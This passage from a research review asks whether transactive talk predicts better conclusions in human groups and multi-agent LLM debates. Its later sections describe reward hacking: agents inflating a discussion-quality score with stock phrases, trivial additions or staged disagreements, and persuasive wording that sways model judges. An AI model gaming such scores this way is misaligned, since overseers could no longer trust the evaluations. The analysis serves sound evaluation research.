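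The experiment changed who worked together, not how they talked within teams. The algorithm counted transactive exchanges, so it favoured pairs who had written to each other often, and who may have worked better together because they already knew each other's proposals. The matched teams also had longer chats during teamwork (34.5 against 20.0 on average), which gave them more chances to mention something that earns a point. Rosé and colleagues also report positive correlations between transactive exchange and team success in a later three-week online course, but that course had no randomly formed teams for comparison.

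Popov and colleagues found no such relationship in 36 pairs of master's students in environmental science. Each pair drew a diagram of the causes and effects of biodiversity loss in tropical forests, and two teachers graded it on the number, correctness and structure of its concepts. The researchers then calculated the share of the diagram's concepts that the pair had discussed in a way that combined both partners' perspectives. This share averaged 39.5% and ranged from 0 to 85.7% across pairs.

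The share of concepts that pairs discussed this way did not predict the grade (β = 0.031, almost no relationship). Of the 17 pairs that discussed up to a third of their concepts this way, 15 passed, as did 16 of the 19 pairs that discussed more. However, with only 36 pairs, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. This includes the 0.26 that Wen and colleagues found, so the two studies do not clearly conflict.

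The chats suggest why the relationship was weak. In some pairs, two strong students divided the work. In another pair, one student did most of the diagram, and the two discussed only 8.3% of the concepts transactively. They got 8.4 out of 10, the highest grade in the study. Another pair challenged each other often but still failed, apparently because they had based their discussion on incorrect information.

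### Whether the group decides correctly

Brigid Barron's 2003 study comes closest to testing how a group's responses to proposals affect whether it gets the right answer. She analysed the conversations of twelve groups of three sixth-graders solving a mathematics problem. More successful groups discussed or accepted correct proposals, while less successful groups ignored or rejected them. Proposals in the less successful groups were also less connected to the preceding conversation. Neither the students' earlier achievement nor the number of correct ideas they generated explained why some groups did better.

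Barron's finding concerns uptake more than transactivity, because a group could succeed by accepting a correct proposal without discussing it. The finding is also partly circular, since a group that rejects a correct proposal will usually get the problem wrong. The study is still informative because it shows that the unsuccessful groups had the ideas they needed but did not use them.

Other groups never properly discuss the information they need. Psychologists study this with hidden profiles, which are tasks where the facts everyone knows favour a worse option and the facts known only to individual members favour a better one. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports that groups typically choose the worse option, and that most still did so when the experimenters gave members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions. The filter cost in the pump discussion is the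 kind of fact that only one member knows. If C had not mentioned it, A and B could have refined each other's arguments about the purchase price at length and still recommended the wrong pump.

Discussion can also strengthen an existing majority, whether or not it is right. *The Crowd Classification Problem* (Becker, Guilbeault and Smith, 2021) examined choices between two options and found that exchanging information tends to increase the majority's share of the vote, so groups that start out mostly wrong tend to become more wrong. When people exchanged numerical estimates before voting, the vote could become less accurate even as the average estimate improved. Participants exchanged votes and estimates rather than arguments, so these effects can occur without shared reasoning.

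Groups that discuss a problem often outperform individuals, though by varying amounts. In *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* (2024), groups were better than individuals at judging whether conclusions followed from their premises, but the gain was modest and smaller than earlier studies had found on another logic puzzle. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes a 2018 study in which groups of five outperformed the average answer of a much larger number of people who had not yet discussed the questions. These comparisons show that discussion can improve accuracy, but not whether the more transactive groups gained more.

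### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define the talk. Wen and colleagues used the two-part rule, but Popov and colleagues counted only concepts that a pair had worked out by combining their views. Hauck and colleagues also counted students who justified their own ideas. A pair that quickly accepts a correct proposal would do well on Barron's measure and badly on Popov and colleagues'. Ten of the pairs in the biodiversity study agreed quickly with little challenge, and all ten passed.

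More able groups might also talk more transactively and perform better, even if the talk has no effect. Hauck and colleagues' results make this plausible for learning, because prior knowledge mattered most. It does not fit Barron's groups, where earlier achievement did not explain success. It is also less likely in Wen and colleagues' experiment, because the two sets of batches had similar amounts of transactive exchange overall and differed in how the algorithm sorted people into teams. Ability can even hide a benefit of transactive talk if the strongest pairs divide the work and talk little, as some did in the biodiversity study, because they raise the average grade of the less transactive pairs.

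Prompted talk may also displace more useful talk. In the sentence-opener experiment described earlier, students given openers for new ideas wrote fewer messages that challenged a partner. Critics of collaboration scripts similarly argue that scripts interfere with collaboration that would have developed naturally. Displacement could explain why some prompts fail, but it is unlikely to be the usual result, since scripts have a small positive effect on knowledge on average.

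The task probably also matters. Azmitia and Montgomery found an advantage for friends only on the hardest problems, and in Wen and colleagues' experiment each member had read about a different energy source. Many of the biodiversity students could do their part alone. Transactive talk may help mainly when members need something from each other. But giving members different information is not enough to produce such talk. Hauck and colleagues gave some groups complementary materials and others identical ones, and found no noticeable difference in how transactively they talked.

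### What could carry over to AI agents

The findings on individual learning apply least to AI agents. A student who explains an idea to a partner may understand it better the next day. An AI agent's underlying model does not change during an ordinary debate, so the agent keeps what it gains only while the messages remain in its input. The effects of scripts and training on students' knowledge are therefore weak evidence of whether similar prompts would improve a group of agents' conclusions.

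Findings that depend on relationships are also weak evidence about AI agents. Friends know each other before they start, and Wen and colleagues' teammates could remember their earlier exchanges, but agents that start each discussion afresh have no such history. Researchers could test whether Wen and colleagues' finding extends to agents by grouping different models that had exchanged many transactive messages on other questions, but the human result gives no reason to expect the same benefit.

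Results about how information moves through a group are more likely to carry over to AI agents, because they don't depend on human memory or motivation. A group of agents cannot use a fact that no agent mentions, and agents that reason carefully from a false premise can still reach a false conclusion. Hidden profiles should matter most when agents have different documents or tools, since copies of one model that all read the same question have much less private information to share. Majority influence already has a parallel in the experiments by Batra and colleagues, where divided groups that became unanimous usually settled on the initial majority's answer.

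Some of the study designs could also carry over to AI agents. Teasley's children who worked alone correspond to agents in a reflection control. Researchers could adapt Barron's analysis for questions with known answers by recording how often a group takes up correct proposals. They would need the same figure for wrong proposals, because agents that agree with everything would otherwise look ideal. Suppose one group accepts 90% of correct proposals and 85% of wrong ones, while another accepts 70% and 20%. The first group has more uptake, but the second is much better at telling correct proposals from wrong ones.

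## Whether the scores predict better conclusions in AI groups

*A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents are more likely to reach the right answer when their discussion scores well. The scores combine how the agents' positions change with a model judge's ratings of their reasoning, but they don't measure transactivity.

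The debates followed the standard procedure, except that the agents also told each other how confident they were. A debate ended when the agents agreed or after five rounds. If they still disagreed, a moderator chose the final answer. In one setting, the agents answered 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. In the other two, which have no right answers, agents represented groups with a stake in city planning, such as public agencies and private industry, or played US politicians debating political statements. They gave their positions on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

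### Four scores based on changes of position

Suppose A, B and C state how far they agree that the buyer should choose pump Y. C knows about the filters and favours Y throughout. A gradually comes to favour Y and gives good reasons. B resists for one round, then switches to Y and gives a poor reason. The numbers are invented, and quality is the judge's rating from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Quality in round 2 | Quality in round 3 |
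|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| B | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Engagement measures how far the agents move, weighted by how well they justify their new positions:

*engagement = sum of (quality × size of move) / (agents × (rounds − 1))*

The score here is (0.8 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.4 × 2) / (3 × 2) = 0.53. C has the best reasons in the group but adds nothing to the score because C never changes position.

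Responsiveness measures whether an agent moves towards the others. An agent gets credit in a round if this is true:

*distance from new position to the others' previous average < distance from old position to the others' previous average*

A gets credit in round 2 and B in round 3, so two of the six possible moves count and the score is 0.33. Weighting each move by its quality lowers the score to 0.20. Pitre and colleagues describe such a weighting, but their formula contains only the yes-or-no condition. B's poorly argued switch gets credit, but A's well-argued step from 0 to 1 does not, because it moved A away from B and C, who had averaged 0 in the previous round.

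Influence asymmetry measures whether one agent does most of the persuading. An agent earns influence whenever another agent moves closer to its previous position, and the amount is the quality of the other agent's message. Dividing by the total gives each agent's share, *p*:

*asymmetry = 1 − H / log(agents), where H = −(sum of p × log p)*

Equal shares of influence give an asymmetry of 0. In the example, C has all the influence, so asymmetry is 1, the worst possible value. But C dominated the discussion only because it had the fact that settled it. Pitre and colleagues accept that unequal influence can be desirable when one agent knows the answer, and they designed the score for settings where every agent has something to contribute.

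Balance measures whether the agents converge gradually. It uses the spread of their positions (the standard deviation) in each round:

*balance = (1 − largest fall in one round / total fall) × (1 − reversals / (rounds − 2))*

A reversal occurs when the spread switches from falling to rising, or from rising to falling. In the example, the spread falls from 1.247 to 0.816 and then to 0, with no reversals. The largest fall is 0.816, so balance is 1 − 0.816 / 1.247 = 0.35. The formula needs at least three rounds. Oddly, a debate in which no agent ever moves gets a perfect balance of 1, because a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero and makes both fractions zero.

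Multiple-choice answers have no distance between them, so Pitre and colleagues adapted the scores for MMLU-Pro. Engagement counts answer changes. An agent is responsive if it switches to an answer with more support among the other agents than its old one. An agent gains influence when another agent adopts its previous answer. Balance uses the entropy of the group's answers instead of the standard deviation.

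### Broken debates, human preferences and right answers

Pitre and colleagues tested whether each score detects its intended fault by instructing GPT-4o agents to misbehave in political debates. The table shows what fraction of its value each score lost. The researchers reversed the asymmetry score so that higher values mean more even influence.

| Instructed fault | Engagement | Responsiveness | Even influence | Balance |
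|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents keep their positions | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Agents ignore each other | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| Agents agree without evidence | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| One agent dominates | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
| Agents flip back and forth | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| The group converges too early | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Each score fell most under the fault it targets. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a score that counts changes of position has to fall when agents stop changing position. The third row is more informative. When agents agreed without evidence, responsiveness fell by less than a third, so it is poor at detecting agents that merely go along with the group.

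Pitre and colleagues then compared the scores with human preferences. For each of the two settings without right answers, annotators read 60 pairs of debates and chose the debate with the better deliberation in each pair. Three annotators judged each pair. The next table shows how often each score picked the same debate as the annotators, where chance is 0.50. The last column shows each score's rank correlation with correctness on MMLU-Pro. The ranges cover three single-model groups (GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14B and Gemini-1.5-Pro) and one mixed group.

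| Score | Agreement, city planning | Agreement, politics | Correlation with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0.49–0.53 | 0.48–0.52 | 0.10–0.13 |
| Consensus | 0.53–0.57 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.17–0.20 |
| Model judge's overall rating | 0.58–0.63 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Engagement | 0.61–0.68 | 0.63–0.67 | 0.46–0.50 |
| Responsiveness | 0.69–0.73 | 0.67–0.71 | 0.47–0.52 |
| Balance | 0.66–0.73 | 0.64–0.71 | 0.46–0.50 |
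| Even influence | 0.70–0.76 | 0.65–0.70 | 0.50–0.55 |
| All four combined | 0.72–0.75 | 0.70–0.74 | 0.52–0.57 |

The process scores did better than consensus or length on both tests. But the annotators were told to consider engagement, responsiveness, fairness of influence and coherence, which are nearly the same properties the scores measure. The agreement therefore shows that the scores roughly match people's judgments when they are told to look for these properties, but not that people would have chosen the same debates without the instructions. With only 60 pairs, the 95% interval around an agreement of 0.75 is also wide, from about 0.64 to 0.86.

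A correlation of more than 0.5 with correctness is high for a process score. The most striking result is that when the initial majority was wrong, groups with high process scores recovered the right answer in 74% of debates, compared with 40% for groups with low scores. Pitre and colleagues don't report how many such debates there were or what cutoff separated high scores from low ones. If there had been 15 such debates in each category, with 11 and 6 recoveries, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 0 to 67 percentage points.

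### Other explanations for the correlation

Part of the recovery result follows from how the scores work. A group that starts with a wrong majority can normally recover only if some agents change their answers. Engagement counts such changes, so it is zero when every agent keeps its first answer. High-scoring groups would therefore tend to recover more often even if agents changed their answers for no good reason.

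Responsiveness has the opposite problem. It gives an agent credit for giving in to a wrong majority, but not for being the first to leave one for the right answer, or for defending the right answer with good reasons. Suppose two of three agents give a wrong answer and the third gives the right one. If the third agent gives in, it moves from an answer that no other agent supports to one that two support, and gets credit. If it instead persuades one of the others, that agent moves from an answer with one other supporter to an answer that also has one, and gets no credit. The same holds for groups of any size, because the first agent to leave a majority for a smaller group never moves to an answer with more support among its peers.

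The scores also don't show whether a peer caused an agent to change its answer. Hao and colleagues found that many agents change their answers when they simply answer again, and Pitre and colleagues did not control for this.

The judge's ratings could also bring correctness into the scores, because a judge that knows the right answer may rate arguments for it more highly, whether or not they build on anything a peer wrote. Bilgin, Sami and Licato (2026), in *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates*, show that such ratings can be highly informative about correctness. GPT-5-mini rated agents' arguments on eight aspects of quality, such as logical structure and how they handled counterarguments, and the group's answer was normally the one with the best-rated arguments. With three small Phi-4 agents on MMLU, an easier relative of MMLU-Pro, this method reached 67.2% accuracy,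 the highest of the decision rules they tried. Bilgin and colleagues attribute such gains to the strength of the judge. However, the judge's ratings can't explain all of Pitre and colleagues' results, because Balance contains no quality rating and still had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.50 with correctness.

Question difficulty could also explain that correlation. On an easy question, agents may find good reasons, settle their differences gradually and give the right answer, while on a hard one they may flip back and forth and get it wrong. Scores would then correlate with correctness across questions even if better discussion never improved an answer. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to run many debates on the same question and check whether the higher-scoring ones reach the right answer more often.

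Accuracy generally improved as the scores rose from low to moderate values, but for several scores it then levelled off or fell. Pitre and colleagues suggest that agents can update too much or respond too readily. Anyone using these scores as targets would need to know the best range, which probably varies with the task and the model. All three models in the study are well behind current ones.

### Why the starting answers matter

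Changing an answer can help a group that starts out wrong but harm one that starts out right. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026) show how much this matters in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*. They ran thousands of three-agent discussions and compared them with 500 human discussions, all on versions of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule. The agents used Qwen3 models or gpt-oss-20b, and could choose when to speak, submit a new answer or leave.

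Each answer received a score from 0 to 1 based on how many cards were right. When none of the three agents began with the fully correct answer, the average score rose by between 0.10 and 0.18, with larger gains when their first answers differed. The average fell by 0.02 when two agents began with the correct answer and by 0.11 when all three did. A score based on how far agents move from their first answers could therefore predict improvement in a set of hard puzzles and decline in a set of easy ones.

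Tak and colleagues also separated conformity in which an agent adopts a majority answer better than its own previous answer from conformity in which the majority answer is worse. Groups with more of the first kind improved more, and groups with more of the second kind improved less or got worse. In AI groups, a single instance of conformity could make the difference between a gain and a loss. Both kinds would get the same responsiveness score if the reasoning looked equally good.

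The AI groups followed majorities more often than the human groups did and settled on an answer earlier. They were also less likely to bring up a card that only one member had originally chosen. The study compares these process measures with group improvement, so it is one of the closest to a test of whether process predicts better conclusions. But the measures only record which answers the agents submitted, so they don't show what the agents did with each other's reasoning.

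*one axis no brake* reports that when most agents start out wrong, debate tends to turn their shared mistake into a confident consensus, so the 74% recovery rate doesn't mean that debate usually corrects a wrong majority. Steering a model to revise its answers more often increased both harmful and beneficial revisions, and steering it to revise less often reduced both. Adding information before the agents revised their answers did help.

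### Discussions that fail to help

Agents can read and respond to each other's reasons and still end up with worse answers. Wynn and colleagues found uniformly negative results on common-sense questions, and they also tested ten group compositions on MMLU and school mathematics problems. On MMLU, debate lowered the accuracy of the majority vote in seven of the ten groups. The largest drop, from 40.0% to 28.0%, was in a group of one Llama and two Mistral agents. In mathematics, debate raised accuracy in six groups and lowered it in four.

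Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and this kind of change counts as responsive. Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce these changes by telling agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximise their payoff. The number of changes from right to wrong did not fall much, and in many cases it rose.

Stronger models can have a similar problem. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answer 200 medical questions, discuss them in six messages and answer again. In pairs, the initially better agent's accuracy fell from 80.3% to 77.7%, while the other's rose from 71.9% to 78.0%. When all three models discussed the questions together, the best one's accuracy fell from 82.5% to 78.5%. A majority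 vote before any discussion scored 78.0%.

Whether discussion helped therefore depends on what its results are compared with. The average agent in a pair improved by nearly two points, but a user would have done better to rely on the best model alone. In groups that included people, both the stronger and the weaker members improved. But those groups answered different questions under different conditions, so the contrast can't show that including people caused the difference.

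Sheffer and colleagues explain the results with a measure calculated before the discussion. It estimates how much a group would gain if its stronger member deferred to the weaker one at the levels of the stronger member's confidence where the weaker one is more often right. Suppose A is unsure about 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 of them right, while B gets 12 of those 20 right. If A deferred to B on all 20, A would gain four percentage points. For the AI pairs, the potential gain was zero, because the weaker agent was not more accurate at any level of the stronger agent's confidence. The potential gain was high in the groups that included people.

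A group whose members complement each other may both talk more transactively and improve more. A process score taken from the transcript would then seem to predict success, even if comparing the members' first answers predicted it just as well. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, similarly identify diverse starting views and well-calibrated statements of confidence as two things ordinary debate lacks.

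Discussion can also remove useful differences between agents. *The Interaction Tax* (Ann, Liu and Tan, 2026) tested teams on 11 optimisation tasks in which a program scores each proposed solution. Some teams combined Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and others used only one of these models. When the agents read each other's complete solutions, their proposals became more alike within one round. Compared with independent work, debate lowered the solution quality of mixed teams by 0.078 on a normalised scale from 0 to 1, and raised that of single-model teams by 0.012. Mixed teams could get a high uptake score because their agents stayed close to the first solution they saw, which is also why they did badly.

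The effect of criticism depended on how easy the fault was to find. In one task, teams had to pack valuable items without exceeding a weight limit, and a critic could suggest removing something heavy. Mixed teams that debated produced a valid solution in ten of ten runs, compared with two of ten for single-model teams. In another task, teams had to choose numbers so that no three were evenly spaced, and violations were harder to spot. Mixed teams succeeded in none of ten runs on this task, and single-model teams in six. On tasks where almost any answer earns some points, the first round of criticism made the solution worse in 17 of 30 runs. The same transactivity code, such as reasoning critique, could therefore predict success on one task and failure on another. The samples are small, and Ann and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to open-ended planning or dialogue.

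*How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* provides some evidence in the other direction. It found that disagreement and debate between two AI coders could be a sign that their final code was accurate, while quick agreement did not guarantee accuracy. Disagreement may be a useful sign when the agents can check each other's reasoning against a shared text.

### Reviews and responsibility in AI teams

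Agents that work on a shared project can also criticise each other at length without improving the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work between eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below $1,000 per patient, but the data provided made it impossible to do both. The task therefore measured how the agents traded safety against cost, not whether they found a right answer.

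With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for the older Sonnet 4.6. Requiring a specialist, another programmer or the manager to review every piece of work did not close the gap, and neither did reviews focused on the safety of the whole system. A group chat partly closed it for the two newest models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the complete system and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone.

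Srinivasan and colleagues then looked for behaviour that could explain the gap. They recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams, but the gap shrank to 4 points after accounting for these three behaviours. It seems to have depended mostly on whether some agent checked the result and acted on it. A coding scheme for how agents respond to each other's reasoning could easily miss this.

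This analysis is a useful example for research on transactivity because it tests whether behaviour during the work accounts for a difference in results. One weakness to avoid is that the model that coded the behaviour had information about how safe each final program was. This could have influenced its codes, although it had to support every positive code with a quotation. On a second task, building a news recommender, the behaviours explained much less of the gap.

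### Tasks that divide the facts between agents

Most of these studies used questions that a single agent could answer alone, so the agents didn't need each other's reasoning. The hidden profiles used with human groups are a better test of whether building on peers leads to better conclusions. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduced HiddenBench, a collection of 65 such tasks for AI agents.

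In one task, four agents must choose where to send people in an emergency. They all know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill, that East Town has shelter and that West City has supplies. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The river is just below the bridge to West City, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and a fire is blocking the truck. The agents must combine these four facts to see that both other routes are unsafe and North Hill is the right choice.

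Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7% right. The groups mostly failed because their members didn't share what they knew. On a subset of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups scored 3.7% in an ordinary discussion and 92.6% when every agent had to disclose all its facts in its first message. For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the figures were 17.3% and 98.2%. Groups also scored 73 to 80% when agents could vote only after each had shared one or two relevant facts and given a reason the leading option might be wrong.

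Human groups have similar trouble. *Consilience* (2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis which found that groups spend much more time discussing facts that everyone knows than facts that only one member has. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that AI groups can lose facts as they talk, while the agents' positions become more alike.

Li and colleagues noticed that the best models acknowledged new information, asked for missing facts and gave reasons when they disagreed, whereas weaker models agreed too soon. The best models' behaviour would often count as transactive, but this was an informal reading of transcripts. Results were also near-perfect after agents were forced to disclose their facts, which suggests that these tasks may need little further reasoning between agents once the facts are shared. Transactive discussions could therefore succeed only because they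 bring out more facts.

The following invented results from 200 discussions show how misleading this could be:

| | Some facts missing | All facts shared | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low transactivity | 8 of 80 right | 14 of 20 right | 22% |
| High transactivity | 2 of 20 right | 56 of 80 right | 58% |

Groups are right 70% of the time when all the facts are shared and 10% of the time when some are missing, however transactive they are. Highly transactive groups are right far more often overall because they share all the facts more often. Adding the transactivity code to a simple count of the shared facts therefore doesn't improve predictions of which groups will be right.

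### A test that would settle more

A stronger test would combine divided facts with transactivity codes, repeated discussions of each task, and measurements taken before the agents talk. One version would work as follows:

1. Choose tasks that no agent can solve from its own facts, and that a single agent with all the facts solves perhaps 60 to 80% of the time. If full information almost guarantees success, there is little left for good reasoning to improve.
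2. Run each task many times with the same models, instructions and division of facts. Comparing discussions of the same task removes differences in difficulty.
3. Record each agent's first answer and confidence, the facts that come out, and the length of the discussion.
4. Have coders score the discussion for transactivity without knowing the right answer or the group's final choice. They should code only the first half, so that the group's success doesn't become part of the evidence for its own prediction.
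5. Compare how well two statistical models predict the final answers in discussions that the researchers held back.

The two models differ in one term:

*basic model: right answer depends on task, first answers, facts shared and length*

*extended model: the same, plus transactivity*

If the extended model predicts no better than the simpler one, transactivity adds nothing useful to the simpler measurements. Both models should include argument length because length alone can make an argument more persuasive. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) found that an agent consulting misleading peers became less accurate as the peers' arguments grew longer.

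Controlling for the number of facts shared can hide one benefit of transactivity. If A asks why C prefers Y, and C then reveals the filter cost, A's question helped the group by bringing out a fact. Researchers should therefore fit the models both with and without this control. If transactivity predicts success only without the control, its value probably lies in bringing out information. If it still predicts success with the control, it may also help agents combine what they know.

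Even a clear link between the scores and better conclusions would only be a correlation. To test whether peers' reasoning improves conclusions, researchers could stop discussions halfway, make several copies of each, and randomly replace the peers' reasoning in some copies with filler that states the same facts and positions. If the groups with the original reasoning reached better conclusions, the reasoning would have contributed something beyond those facts and positions.

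The test would need about 350 discussions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70% accuracy, even if all the discussions were independent.

No published study seems to have tested whether transactivity codes predict better conclusions in groups of AI agents. Pitre and colleagues related process to correctness but scored changes of position, and Li and colleagues used suitable tasks but did not code the messages. The nearest design is a study of people, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), in which 138 groups of three chose between candidates after each member had received different information. The researchers recorded whether all three members chose correctly. They also coded each message for whether it asked for information, contributed it, coordinated the decision or agreed with a choice, with kappas between 0.66 and 0.79. Replacing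 the people with agents and adding codes for what members do with each other's reasoning would produce much of the test described here.

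## What happens when agents are prompted or trained towards the score

If transactivity codes predict better conclusions, developers will want agents to score higher on them. They can tell agents to build on each other's points, pick the prompts whose discussions score highest, or use the score as a reward in training. Any of these can raise the score without improving the agents' reasoning. When this happens in training, researchers call it reward hacking. The model earns more reward but gets no better, or even gets worse, at what the reward was meant to measure.

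### Three ways to inflate the score

In the pump discussion, B's turn 5 ("I agree with everyone, Y") fails the two-part rule because it gives no reason. B could easily have scored higher:

| What B does | Rewritten turn 5 |
|---|---|
| Uses a stock phrase of reference | Building on A's five-year total, Y is better because it costs less. |
| Adds something true but trivial | Building on A's five-year total, Y saves 200, which is 40 a year. |
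| Stages a disagreement | I wasn't convinced, because X is 300 cheaper to buy. But A's total settles it, so Y. |

Like turn 2, the stock phrase passes the two-part rule but fails the strict operational rule, because A had already said all of it.

The trivial addition is harder to classify under the strict rule. B calculates the saving from A's two totals, and the result is new to the discussion. But A had already shown that Y is cheaper, and the size of the saving follows immediately from those totals.

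In the staged disagreement, B raises an objection that A had already answered by including the purchase price, then drops the objection. A coder could still label the exchange conflict-oriented consensus building, the highest-ranked social mode. Agents can also spread the objection and concession over several turns, so the transcript moves from conflict to consensus as a good discussion might.

None of this requires an intent to deceive. A model told to build on other people's ideas will tend to write the phrases that people use when they do so. Training can have the same effect by reinforcing whatever happened to score well. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as a sum:

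*judge's score = true quality + bias + noise*

Training towards the score can increase either of the first two terms. If writing "Building on A's total" is easier to learn than reasoning better, the bias will grow first.

Some process scores are high even when nobody has trained agents towards them. Jang and colleagues found that monologues by agents that never saw each other's turns scored at least as well as real debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good. In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) reviews 1,980 five-agent discussions on topics from citizens' assemblies. The agents did about as well as people on procedural standards such as respect and justification. Flechtner also measured whether participants who weigh the considerations similarly also rank the policies similarly. This index reliably rises when human assemblies deliberate successfully, but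 for the agents it rose only slightly, and only on some topics.

Developers can stage disagreement themselves by assigning agents opposing views. Wan and colleagues gave each agent a yes-or-no stance and some of the facts about an issue, and the agents mentioned fewer of the facts as their positions converged. When GPT-4.1 agents passed messages along a chain about topics in the news, only about 27% of the important facts still appeared anywhere in the last of three rounds. The figure was 63% for Gemini 3 and 71% for Qwen 3.5. The agents may have taken the missing facts into account without repeating them, but these figures still show that a move from opposition to agreement is poor evidence that agents have combined what they know.

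### How wording sways model judges

Inflated turns are a particular problem when a model judge does the coding, because judges react to wording as well as content. *Can You Trick the Grader?* (2025) found that all 14 judges it tested often scored wrong mathematical solutions higher when the solutions contained persuasive language. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that, for models judging images and text, ordinary plausible explanations shifted judgments about as much as deliberate persuasion did.

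Newer judges still show some of these biases but not others. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) showed judges pairs of answers, changed something that should not affect the verdict, and checked whether the verdict changed. Swapping the order of the answers had often changed the verdicts of two older judges, but it hardly affected five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer models also penalised padding, which GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded. But an emotional tone or an invented citation still changed many of their verdicts.

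On questions with a definite answer, these five judges chose the better answer between 94 and 98% of the time. Changes of tone and added padding reduced this to between 77 and 84%. Both answers in each pair were correct, and the better one was only clearer and more coherent. An emotional rewrite may have made the better answer less clear, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable.

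Judges also differ in what they reward. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three models preferred answers with added filler, Claude preferred the shorter versions, and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Researchers therefore have to test the judge they plan to use, for example by adding stock phrases to some turns, deleting them from others, and checking whether the judge's codes change.

Adding more judges may not help, because they can make the same mistake. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes a business plan for a tutoring company in China, which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 9.9 out of 10 and Claude 4.5 Opus rated 9.3. Both praised its presentation and missed that China had banned this kind of business in 2021. When the judges had to recall relevant knowledge before rating the plan, Claude's score fell to 6.5, but Gemini's stayed at 9.9.

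These studies asked for overall judgments of quality, so they don't show how far wording sways a judge that applies transactivity codes.

### Prompting towards a better pattern

Vogel and colleagues' sentence-opener experiment shows that prompts can change how people talk, but it doesn't show that they reason better. Openers for referring to a partner led to more integration and longer disagreements, and the researchers didn't count the openers' own words towards that length.

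But the same pairs used fewer words to put forward their own thoughts (214 against 292). The experiment didn't measure learning or the quality of the pairs' solutions, so we can't tell whether the extra integration was useful or merely a result of the openers.

*From Diagnosis to Redesign* (Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately five agents scored 72 student essays from 1 to 6. Expert raters had placed twelve essays at each score. All the agents ran on Qwen 2.5 72B and wrote one turn each. The first proposed a score, the second gave evidence from the essay, the third linked the evidence to the score, the fourth could object, and the fifth decided. Each agent had the scoring rubric and the full transcript so far. The final score matched the experts' exactly for 20 essays (27.8%), whereas random guessing would match about 12.

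Two people coded each turn with the Conversational Argument Coding Scheme and settled their disagreements by discussion. Khatri and colleagues then compared accurate and inaccurate debates using epistemic network analysis, which looks at which codes occur together instead of how often each one occurs:

1. For every pair of codes, the analyst counts how often both occur within a chosen window of turns. Here the window was the whole debate.
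2. Each debate becomes a list of these counts. The ten codes that occurred in the essay debates form 45 pairs.
3. The analyst rescales the lists so that debates don't differ merely because one contains more codes.
4. The analyst places the debates on a map, where those with similar connections lie close together. Khatri and colleagues chose the first axis to separate the accurate debates from the inaccurate ones as well as possible.

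A connection in such a network means only that two codes occurred in the same window. In the pump discussion, the network would connect C's challenge in turn 6 to B's agreement in turn 5, even though C was responding to A.

Accurate debates had stronger connections among justification, agreement, elaboration and assertion, while inaccurate debates had stronger connections among proposals, challenges and responses. Justification usually meant citing a criterion from the rubric. The two groups were 1.19 standard deviations apart on the first axis, a large difference.

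**The true difference is probably smaller.** An axis chosen to separate two groups will separate them somewhat even if the labels are random. If the 45 pairs varied like ten independent quantities, random groups of 20 and 52 debates would typically be about 0.8 standard deviations apart. With twenty such quantities, they would be about 1.2 apart. Researchers could check this by shuffling the labels many times and choosing a new axis each time.

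Difficulty could also explain the pattern, as it could for Pitre and colleagues' scores. An essay that is hard to score gives the agents more reason to challenge each other and makes a wrong final score more likely.

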